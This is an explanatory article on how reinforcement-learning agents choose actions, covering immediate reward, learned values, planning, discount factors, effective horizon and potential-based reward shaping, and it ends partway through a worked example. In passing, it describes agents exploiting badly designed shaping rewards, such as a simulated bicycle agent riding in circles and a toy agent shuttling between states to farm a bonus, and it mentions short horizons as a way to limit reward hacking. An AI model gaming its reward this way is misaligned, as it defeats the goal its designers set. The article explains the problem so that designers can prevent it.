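# Immediate Reward or Planning Ahead: How Artificial Agents Choose Actions

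## Three ways to choose an action

An artificial agent is a program or machine that acts repeatedly in an environment, where each action affects the situation it meets next. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that run commands on a computer are all agents. At each step, an agent can choose an action in three ways. It can compare the immediate reward of each action, compare previously learned estimates of how much reward will follow each action in the long run, or simulate what each action would lead to and compare the results.

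Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. Control engineers use much the same mathematics with different terms. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that they call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and use costs instead of rewards.

Choosing by learned estimates of long-run reward is both quick and far-sighted, so the three methods don't fit on a single scale from quick and short-sighted to slow and far-sighted. A problem with three states is enough to show why.

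### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent takes an action based on its state, meaning whatever information about its situation it can use to choose. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto propose that states, actions and rewards are enough to describe any problem of learning to reach a goal, though they acknowledge that this description may not be useful for some problems.

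Such a set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's state leaves out its battery charge, the same action in the same state will sometimes succeed and sometimes strand the robot, for reasons the agent cannot detect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design among the modelling choices that can break the theory's assumptions.

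In the small problem, an agent in state S can take a snack, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Or it can work, which gives 0 and leads to state B. From B it can continue to state C or go back to S, and either move gives 0. From C it can only finish, which gives 10 and ends the episode.

The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that works, continues and finishes collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return from S is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The snack gives a return of 1.

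Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. In this example, one needless trip from B back to S and out again delays the reward of 10 by two steps and cuts the return from 8.1 to about 6.6. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and maximises only the next reward.

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. A value is the return the agent can expect from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. The same state can therefore have different values under different policies. If the agent chose by fair coin toss at S and at B, S would be worth about 3.2 and B about 5.9, while under the best policy they are worth 8.1 and 9. Below, "value" means the value under the best policy unless another policy is named.

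The last term is the world model, which predicts the next state and reward after an action. For the snack problem, it has five entries, one per action. The model can be given in advance, like the rules of chess, or learned, as is usually necessary for a robot.

### The Bellman equation

Checking every possible future would be a hopeless way to find the best values, and here it would never end, since the agent can shuttle between S and B forever. The Bellman equation avoids this by tying the value of each state to the values of the states one step later:

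V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × E[ V\*(s′) ] ]

On the left, V\*(s) is the value of state s if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. "Max over a" means computing the bracket for every available action a and keeping the largest result. R(s, a) is the immediate reward expected for taking a in s. The symbol s′ stands for the next state, and E for an average over the possible next states, each weighted by its probability. In the snack problem every action has one certain outcome, so no averaging is needed. The factor γ discounts the next state's value for the one step of delay. The value of a state is therefore the largest available sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value. The quantity in the outer bracket is the value of an action, usually written Q\*(s, a).

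At C, finishing gives a reward of 10 and nothing follows, so C is worth 10. At B, continuing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going back is worth 0.9 times the value of S. At S, the snack is worth 1, and working is worth 0.9 times the value of B. The values of S and B depend on each other, but only one pair of numbers satisfies both equations. If going back were the best choice at B, working at S would only lead back to S, losing a tenth of the value at each step, so S would have to get its value from the snack. S would then be worth 1 and B would be worth 0.9, which is less than the 9 from continuing. So B is worth 9 and S is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Sutton and Barto give the general result that a problem with finitely many states, actions and rewards has one such equation per state, and the system has exactly one solution.

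| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | take the snack | 1 | end | 1 |
| S | work | 0 | B | 8.1 |
| B | continue | 0 | C | 9 |
| B | go back | 0 | S | 7.29 |
| C | finish | 10 | end | 10 |

Going back from B has a value of 7.29, which may look surprisingly high. This is the value if the agent acts well afterwards, so the mistake only delays it by two steps.

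Agents can seldom solve real problems exactly. An exact solution requires an accurate world model, states that satisfy the Markov property, and enough computing power, and usually at least one of these is missing. Backgammon meets the first two conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. In practice, agents therefore work with estimated values.

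### The same choice, made three times

A myopic agent in S compares the values in the reward column, 1 and 0, and takes the snack, which ends the episode with a return of 1. If it started in B, it would have no basis for choosing, since both actions there give a reward of 0.

Myopic choice is sometimes the right approach. Sutton and Barto point out that if actions affected only the immediate reward and never the next state, picking the largest reward each time would also maximise the return. Murphy gives the practical example of a system that picks advertisements for web pages, modelled so that the advertisement shown does not affect which page comes up next. Once the system has good estimates of which advertisement people click on, it gains nothing by looking further ahead. In contrast, myopic choice fails with the snack because the snack ends the episode, and with it any chance of reaching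 C.

The second agent has the last column of the table in memory. In S it compares 8.1 with 1 and works. In B it compares 9 with 7.29 and continues, and in C it finishes and collects the 10. Each choice took at most one comparison, the same as for the myopic agent. At no point did it simulate anything, and nothing in its memory records that working leads to B or that B leads to C. (How it came by the numbers is a question about learning.)

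The third agent has a world model, consisting of the reward and next-state columns, but no stored values. It plans at decision time by simulating consequences just before it acts. Looking up to three steps ahead from S, it finds four possible courses. Taking the snack gives 1. Working, continuing and finishing gives 8.1. Working, going back and then taking the snack gives 0.81, and working, going back and working again gives 0. The agent takes the first action of the best course, so it chooses to work.

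Two of the three agents choose correctly, and the one that uses learned values is as quick as the agent that chooses wrongly by immediate reward. Looking up a learned value takes no longer than looking up a reward, but the value estimates all the reward that follows. Sutton and Barto describe the optimal values as making long-term return "locally and immediately available". Computer scientists call a choice greedy when it is based only on local considerations, and they usually mean it as a warning. The warning is justified for choices based on immediate reward, but choosing greedily by accurate long-run values is the best possible policy.

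An agent that chooses by learned values is not myopic in the sense of γ = 0, because the 8.1 in its table already includes the effect of the 10 at the end. Writers on the subject sometimes confuse this method with choosing by immediate reward. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, for example, attributes the speed of choice by learned values to the fact that it "myopically considers the value of the current state/action only". This is a fair description of the lookup, since the agent consults only one row of its table.

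Slow and far-sighted come apart too. Give the planner only two steps of simulation. The snack still scores 1, every course that begins with work scores 0, and the planner takes the snack after more computing than either of its rivals needed. (It could avoid this by adding a stored value at the point where the simulation stops.)

A reactive policy gives an action in one quick computation, without simulating the future, so the myopic agent and the agent with stored values are both reactive. A model-free method learns values or a policy directly from experience, without a world model. A model-based method uses a world model, but not necessarily when choosing an action. In background planning, an agent runs its model between actions to improve its stored values, then chooses actions reactively. A model-based agent therefore may or may not plan before it acts, although psychologists and neuroscientists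 mostly use the term for agents that do.

### What each agent pays

An agent that stores values does the hard work while learning instead of when choosing. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe this as replacing computation with memory. In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, Daw explains that a model-free agent can choose easily once it has learned, but its learning problem is hard because it has to estimate long-run sums of reward directly from experience. A model-based agent has the simpler task of learning immediate rewards and one-step transitions, but has to string them together when it chooses.

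The snack problem has the same pattern. The 8.1 for working reflects a reward three steps away, so a model-free agent can learn it only after runs that reach C, usually many of them. The planner needs to have tried each of the five actions once, in any order, because each action here always has the same result.

| Agent | Computing per action | Experience needed beforehand | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
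| Myopic | One comparison of rewards | Enough to estimate each immediate reward | The immediate reward of each action |
| Stored values | One comparison of values | Much, since distant rewards have to show up in the estimates | A long-run value for each action in each state |
| Planner | Many simulated steps, growing fast with depth | Less, and none if the designer supplies the world model | The reward and next state (or their probabilities) for each action |

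Of the three methods, only planning can require an unmanageable amount of computation. With two actions available at every step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering over a million sequences of actions. Even the best supercomputers cannot follow every line of play to the end of a chess game, according to *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*. A planner that skips some sequences saves time but may miss a good one.

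An agent that relies on stored values tends to be limited by how much experience it needs. Murphy warns that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a serious problem when each interaction wears down a robot or costs money. Memory can also be a limit. Most problems of interest have far more states than a table could list, so designers replace the table with a function that approximates it, often a neural network, and the approximation introduces errors.

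Another choice is what to store. An agent could keep one value per state (S 8.1, B 9, C 10), which takes three entries instead of the five in the table above. But to choose an action in S, it would also need one step of lookahead and a world model, so that it knows working leads to B and gives a reward of 0. Storing a value for each action takes more room but removes the need for both.

Psychologists draw a similar line between habits and goal-directed action. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman give the example of driving home from work. A driver can follow the usual route out of habit, but has to plan to stop at the shop when someone has asked for toilet paper. For Dolan and Dayan, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the person or animal wants that outcome at the time. A habit is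 a response that past reward has reinforced, whatever the outcome is worth now. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe the classic test with rats that learned to press a lever for food. Once the food had begun to make them ill, rats with moderate training pressed much less, while rats with long training kept pressing, much as a stored value stays the same until new experience corrects it. On the theory that Daw and colleagues proposed, habits correspond to model-free values and goal-directed action to model-based ones, though Daw cautions that the brain may have several model-based mechanisms rather than a single system. Neither category matches the myopic agent, because even a habit, on this account, rests on an estimate of long-run reward. Drummond and Niv also stress that neither system is irrational.

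## Deciding how far ahead the agent should look

The discount factor γ is usually the first thing to settle because it determines which future rewards can influence a choice. As a rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ) converts it into a number of steps, which Lefebvre and Durand (2024) call the planning horizon in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. For an agent that acts ten times a second, the steps convert to seconds as follows.

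| γ | Horizon in steps | Horizon in seconds | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.61 |

Rewards count for gradually less the further away they are, and one at the horizon still counts for a little over a third of its size. The rule measures the horizon in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. If engineers double the rate to twenty actions a second and leave γ at 0.99, the agent looks five seconds ahead instead of ten. To keep the ten-second horizon, they would have to raise γ to about 0.995.

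In the snack problem, the snack gives a return of 1 and working gives 10γ², so working is the better choice when γ is above about 0.32. At that value, the rule of thumb gives a horizon of only 1.5 steps, but the reward for finishing, two steps away, is still worth as much as the snack after discounting because it starts out ten times as large. If finishing gave 2 instead of 10, γ would have to be above about 0.71 for working to be better.

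Raising γ from 0.32 towards 1 changes the values but not the agent's behaviour. Lefebvre and Durand cite a general result that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor. (At exactly 1, going back from B costs nothing, so the agent has no reason to finish soon.)

Below the threshold, the preferred action can change more than once as γ increases. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small environment in which the agent goes left for very low and very high γ and right in between. The same thing happens if one branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and another of 10 after four steps, while the other branch gives 4 after one step. The first branch is better when γ is below about 0.26 or above about 0.62. So if two values of γ produce the same behaviour, a designer can't assume that the values between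 them will too.

### When the immediate reward is enough

A myopic agent loses nothing if its actions don't affect the situations it meets later, as with the web advertisements in the previous section. Researchers call such problems contextual bandits. Lefebvre and Durand measure how far a problem is from this case with action variation. For each pair of actions in the same state, they add up the absolute differences between the actions' next-state probabilities. Action variation is the largest of these totals across all states. It ranges from 0, where a myopic agent is enough, to 2. The snack problem scores 2 because its actions are certain to lead to different places.

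Lefebvre and Durand accept recommendation as a bandit problem when current recommendations do not affect the outcomes of future ones, but this condition can easily fail. Suppose a news site can show each visitor a sensational headline, which 30% of visitors click, or a sober one, which 20% click. After the sensational headline 70% of visitors return the next day, and after the sober one 90% do. Showing the sensational headline every day yields 0.3/(1 − 0.7) = 1 click per visitor in the long run, while showing the sober one yields 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The myopic choice halves the total, even though the action variation is only 0.4. If the designer treats each visit as unrelated to the others, the agent will keep favouring the sensational headline because its click rate is higher. Comparing how often visitors return after each headline would expose the problem.

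An action that changes the next state may still be harmless if all the states it could lead to are about equally good. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a task that limit the loss from a short horizon when the world model is accurate. One of their bounds, which Lefebvre and Durand restate, multiplies the action variation by the largest difference in value between any two states, so the loss is small if either factor is small.

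Immediate reward is also enough if it already includes the future. Suppose the designer replaces the reward of 0 for working with 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the discounted value of B. A myopic agent in S will then work. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point for any problem in which the agent has the optimal values. The difficulty is that someone has to find those values first. (Shaping rewards, which the next section covers, are a related way to put such guesses into the reward.)

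### Why looking less far can work better

An agent with imperfect knowledge can do better by ignoring part of the future, even when the future matters. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by distinguishing two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the task and is used to measure how good a policy is. The agent computes its policy using the guidance discount factor, γ, which the designer can set lower than γ_eval.

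Their agent estimates a world model from n samples of each action in each state, and then computes the policy that would be best in that model under γ. Compared with the best possible policy, and with both scored in the real environment under γ_eval, its loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. R_max is the largest possible reward, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ.

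The first term is the loss from ignoring the future, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from estimation error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The total therefore tends to be lowest at some intermediate γ, which rises as data accumulate.

A longer horizon, meaning a higher γ, makes errors in the estimated transitions more dangerous because more policies could be optimal. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state can be optimal, so these errors can't mislead the agent. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be optimal when γ is close to 1. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a poor one looks best through sampling luck. Statisticians call this problem overfitting, as when a flexible curve fits the noise in a small data set.

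The bound is far too loose to use for calculating γ. In that ten-state problem, with 20 samples of each action and γ = 0.99, its second term is thousands of times R_max, although no policy can lose more than 100 times R_max.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour to learn from. For a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased. Averaged over all the problems, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. That is a horizon of about three steps, although the task was scored over about a hundred. Random problems probably favour short horizons, though, because each action can lead to any of five states and the effects of a choice soon fade. Those effects would last longer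 in a maze with one distant exit.

A second test used an accurate simulator but limited the number of simulated runs before each action. The agent again collected the most reward with an intermediate depth of lookahead, and the best depth grew as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Lefebvre and Durand later derived a bound that accounts for the task's structure and is tighter when the estimated model is fairly good or γ is close to 1. They also argue that short horizons help most when the agent can't observe the full state, which is true of most practical problems. The right horizon may also differ from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learned more efficiently by looking less far ahead wherever its world model had accumulated larger errors. *AdaGamma* (2026) explores a related idea, a discount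 factor that depends on the state.

Some designers have a separate reason for a short horizon, which is to limit reward hacking.

### How much lookahead a task needs

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to store values or policies, succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. Their answer starts from a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one m times with random actions until the episode ends, and averages the returns. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

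The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m), where A is the number of available actions, k is the number of steps searched exhaustively, and m is the number of random completions needed with that k to find the optimal policy at least half the time. If a task with three actions needs one step of exhaustive search and 81 random completions, its effective horizon is 1 + log_3(81) = 1 + 4 = 5. The experience required grows exponentially with the effective horizon instead of with the full length of the task.

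k = 1 is enough for the snack problem. Under coin-toss behaviour, B is worth about 5.9, so working is worth 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.3 and beats the snack, even though the reward of 10 is three actions away. The two-step planner in the previous section failed because it counted all rewards beyond its search as zero, whereas random completions give a rough estimate of them.

To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments comprising 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 grid worlds, some of them shortened. They listed every state in each environment, up to tens of millions, to compute exact values. In 104 of the 155, an agent was optimal if it picked the action with the highest value, assuming random actions afterwards. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those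 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon also correlated well with how much experience the algorithms needed in each environment. The rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, another standard algorithm, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for the best earlier measure. It correctly predicted whether training would succeed 86% of the time for both algorithms. Always guessing success would have been right about 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, and two older measures reached 85% for DQN. The 86% somewhat overstates the measure's accuracy, because the cut-off between predicted success and failure was the one that worked best on these same environments.

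In a follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of the environments, choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return.

A short effective horizon does not justify a low γ. Laidlaw and colleagues used γ = 1 throughout, and their random completions run to the end of the episode. Even if all of a task's rewards arrive at the end, the effective horizon can still be short, as long as a better first action leads to a better average result. It is long when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, because random completions almost never find that sequence. A designer can rarely compute the effective horizon, since that requires a full table of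 the environment, but can run the simple algorithm in a simulator to see how well it performs.

### Shortening the horizon with a guess

Cheng and colleagues combine a low discount factor with a heuristic h(s), a rough guess of each state's long-run value. They replace the reward r with r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and the discount factor γ with λγ, where s′ is the next state and λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the agent faces the original problem, and at λ = 0 it considers only the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state.

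In the snack problem with γ = 0.9, setting λ = 0.3 cuts the discount factor to 0.27. Without a heuristic, working is then worth 10 × 0.27² = 0.73, so the agent takes the snack. If the heuristic h is the coin-toss value, working earns an immediate reward of 0.7 × 0.9 × 5.9 = 3.7, so the agent works. This guess of 5.9 is well below B's true value of 9, but it still favours the right action. A bad guess can mislead the agent, so Cheng and colleagues raise λ towards 1 during training, which gradually removes the heuristic's influence.

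In tests on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting, the method sped up learning on all five tasks, though only slightly on one (HalfCheetah), and on another (Swimmer) it may have settled on a worse policy. Shortening the horizon by lowering the discount factor in the same gradual way, but without a heuristic to account for later rewards, brought no improvement over the same learner at its usual discount.

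### Tasks that are too long to shorten

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering γ is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse, as when a robot gets a reward only on reaching a goal. With γ = 0.9, the reward for a goal 500 steps away has a weight of about 10⁻²³, too small for any learning algorithm to distinguish from its own errors.

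More data may not make long horizons workable either. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four tasks, and none made any progress on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Park and colleagues attribute much of this to how most such agents learn values, which is by correcting each estimate towards the estimate for a later step, so that errors pass backwards and accumulate.

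Their remedy keeps γ the same but has the agent add up the actual rewards over many steps, for example 64, before it relies on a stored estimate, so errors pass through fewer estimates. Combining this with a policy that first picks a subgoal and then the actions to reach it produced the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them.

Jiang and colleagues found that the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate, but the robot results suggest that this lengthening can stall when the learning method adds errors at every step. Ignoring all rewards beyond the horizon is riskier still. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task in which a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at every step but leads to a large penalty just after the agent's horizon ends. An agent that scores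 only the steps within its horizon chooses the greedy action however much data it has. The example is artificial, but any delayed penalty beyond the horizon has the same effect.

### Signs of a wrong horizon

An agent whose horizon is too short collects small early rewards and runs into penalties later. It may wander when it is far from any reward, because all its actions look equally worthless, but it performs well when it starts near the goal. During training, the return computed with the agent's own γ rises smoothly and levels off, while the score on the real task stays low and improves little with more data.

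An agent that looks too far ahead can do worse than it predicts. When Jiang and colleagues raised γ, the policy's score in the estimated model kept improving, but past some point its score in the real environment got worse. In agents that learn values, the usual training curves can hide this gap between prediction and result. Park and colleagues built a combination lock in which the agent has to remember hundreds or thousands of correct actions in a row, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. Engineers normally plot the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between an estimate and its training target, and this was similar for one-step and 64-step updates. But the values learned from one-step updates were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the end. Engineers can check for this by comparing the value an agent predicts at the start of an episode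 with the return it then collects.

The most direct way to choose γ is to try several values and score every run with the same evaluation measure. Each run's own discounted return is unsuitable because, with positive rewards, a higher γ produces larger numbers for the same behaviour. When only recorded data are available, Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which involves learning a model from two-thirds of the data, computing a policy for each candidate γ, and scoring each policy in a second model learned from the remaining third. In their random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size, although a small validation set can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

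## Adding step-by-step rewards without changing the goal

Many tasks give an agent very few rewards to learn from. A robot that has to put a cup on a shelf might get a reward of 1 when the cup is in place and 0 at every other step. Sparse rewards like these define the goal clearly but make learning slow, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any wrong choice ends the episode, a random agent succeeds about once in a million episodes. Until its first success, every episode returns 0, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

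Huge amounts of practice can make up for some of this, but a physical robot can't practise on the scale that a game-playing agent can. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) notes that the game-playing agent OpenAI Five needed 180 years' worth of play for each day of training.

The usual remedy is a shaping reward, which is added to the task's own reward to guide learning. Most are based on signs of progress. In HumanoidBench, a set of robot tasks that *RDA* (2026) uses for testing, the developers' hand-written rewards combine object tracking, closeness to the goal and penalties for poor balance.

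Rewarding an agent for progress towards a goal can go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. In their first experiments, as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it collected reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away.

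The same loop can occur in the snack problem. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 whenever the agent enters B, to encourage work. With γ = 0.9, working, continuing and finishing now returns 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. But the agent can also go back from B to S and enter B again, collecting 2 on every second step. Repeating this forever returns 2 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.81² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53, so the best policy is now never to finish. This happens with any bonus above 1.9. With a smaller bonus, the agent still finishes.

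### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that rules out such loops. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with a lower potential. In the snack problem, let B have a potential of 2 and every other state 0. Entering B adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and leaving B subtracts 2. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted by 0.9, and a trip from S to B and back adds 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. The agent again gains nothing by shuttling between S and B, and finishing yields the original 8.1.

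The theorem is that a problem with this shaping reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the original, whatever potentials the designer picks. One proof adds up the shaping rewards along a course of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and with every later potential except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it leaves

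shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every course of action. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) is 0 if the final state has a potential of 0. If the interaction never ends, the term approaches 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, the total reward for every course of action from a given start changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If outcomes are random, the same is true of the average total rewards.

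Klassen points out that under any policy, good or bad, the shaped value of a state is its original value minus its potential. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best in the shaped problem therefore also falls 0.5 short in the original problem. This matters because agents rarely find the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward cannot be written as a difference of potentials, it may make a poor policy optimal, though not necessarily in the task at hand. For example, a bonus of 1 for entering B fits no potential, but it is harmless in the snack problem, where shuttling would return 5.26 and finishing 9.1. If finishing gave a reward of 5 instead of 10, the same bonus would make shuttling better, at 5.26 against 5.05. A designer who uses another form of shaping reward therefore has to know the rewards and transitions well enough to rule this out, which is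 unnecessary with the potential-based form. Grześ (2017) states in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that other forms can preserve the best policy, but only if the designer fits them to the particular transition probabilities.

### Where episodes end, and which discount factor to use

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can make the agent choose the wrong final state when an episode has more than one. In an example from Grześ, entering one final state earns a reward of 100 and entering the other earns nothing, but a designer has carelessly given the first a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent chooses the second state. This happens for any γ above about 0.1.

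Setting the potential of every final state to 0 solves this. Engineers often cut off an episode after a fixed number of steps. The state where it stops then counts as final and has a potential of 0 for that episode, but it keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Giving all final states the same non-zero potential is safe only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, giving both endings of the snack problem a potential of 50 would make the agent take the snack, because it would add 45 to the snack, which ends the episode in one step, but only about 36 to finishing, which takes three.

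If potentials rise on the way to the goal but the potential at the end is 0, the step that reaches the goal carries a large negative shaping reward. This negative reward cancels the shaping rewards collected along the way, though an engineer reading the logs might mistake it for a bug.

The discount factor in the shaping term also has to match the agent's own. Suppose the agent discounts with γ but the shaping term is simply Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This can be split into two parts:

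Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is harmless, but the remaining term is a bonus for being in a state with a high potential, and the agent can collect it repeatedly. This bonus is a tenth of the potential per step at γ = 0.9 and a hundredth at γ = 0.99, so a mismatch may cause no harm if the potentials are small compared with the task's rewards. In the snack problem, Φ(B) would have to exceed 19 before shuttling became better than finishing.

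### How good the potential has to be

Any potential preserves the best policy, but some help much more than others. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, V\*. In the snack problem, the potentials are then 8.1 for S, 9 for B and 10 for C. The shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 for working and 1 + 0 − 8.1 = −7.1 for taking the snack. The table compares this potential with the earlier ones. Its last three rows give the total return from S for three courses of action.

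| | Task reward only | Bonus of 2 for entering B | Φ(B) = 2, others 0 | Φ = V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: take the snack | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7.1 |
| S: work | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| B: continue | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B: go back | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.71 |
| C: finish | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Return from the snack | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7.1 |
| Return from finishing | 8.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Return from shuttling forever | 0 | 10.53 | 0 | −8.1 |

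With Φ = V\*, the best action in every state has a shaped reward of 0 and every suboptimal action has a negative shaped reward, so even a myopic agent acts optimally. This again requires already knowing the optimal values.

With a potential of 2 for B, a myopic agent in S chooses to work, because working scores 1.8 and the snack scores 1. In B, both actions score −2, so it has no basis for choosing between them. With a worse potential, 3 for S and 2 for B, working in S scores −1.2 against −2 for the snack, and going back from B scores 0.7 against −2 for continuing. The myopic agent then moves back and forth between S and B forever, even though the shaping reward has the form the theorem requires. An agent that maximises the full return at γ = 0.9 still finishes.

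This doesn't contradict the theorem, which protects only agents that maximise the full return with the γ in the shaping term. For a myopic agent, the matching term has γ = 0 and shrinks to −Φ(s). That is the same for every action in a state, so it would leave the agent taking the snack as before. Shaping can make a short-sighted agent look further ahead only by breaking the rule about matching discount factors, and the agent then depends on the quality of the potential. (The heuristic method of Cheng and colleagues makes the same trade. It ranks actions exactly as an agent would if it received potential-based shaping with the full γ and the heuristic as its potential, but discounted with the lower factor λγ.)

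Some experimental evidence supports this. Westenbroek and colleagues (2022) trained controllers directly on hardware with a discount factor of 0, using long-run values obtained in simulation. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) reports that Westenbroek's team had to raise the discount factor when those values were too inaccurate.

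In practice, a designer approximates V\* from whatever is easy to measure. Ng and colleagues did so for a grid in which the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the opposite corner. Each attempted move succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so a good agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step. Their potential was minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, or −12.5 for a square ten moves from the goal. They also tried half that amount to test a cruder guess. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they based the potential on how many it had already collected.

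### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simpler way to get the same effect. Agents that store action values (Q-values) usually correct them after every step. In Q-learning, the standard method, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

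Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other instead starts with Φ(s) added to its value for every action in state s. If both go through the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step. In the snack problem with Φ(B) = 2, suppose the first learner starts with all values at 0, the second starts with 2 for both actions in B, and each correction moves an estimate halfway to its target.

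- When they work in S, the first learner receives 1.8 and adds half of it, 0.9, to its estimate for working. The second receives no reward but sees a next state worth 2, which after discounting is also 1.8, so it adds 0.9 too.
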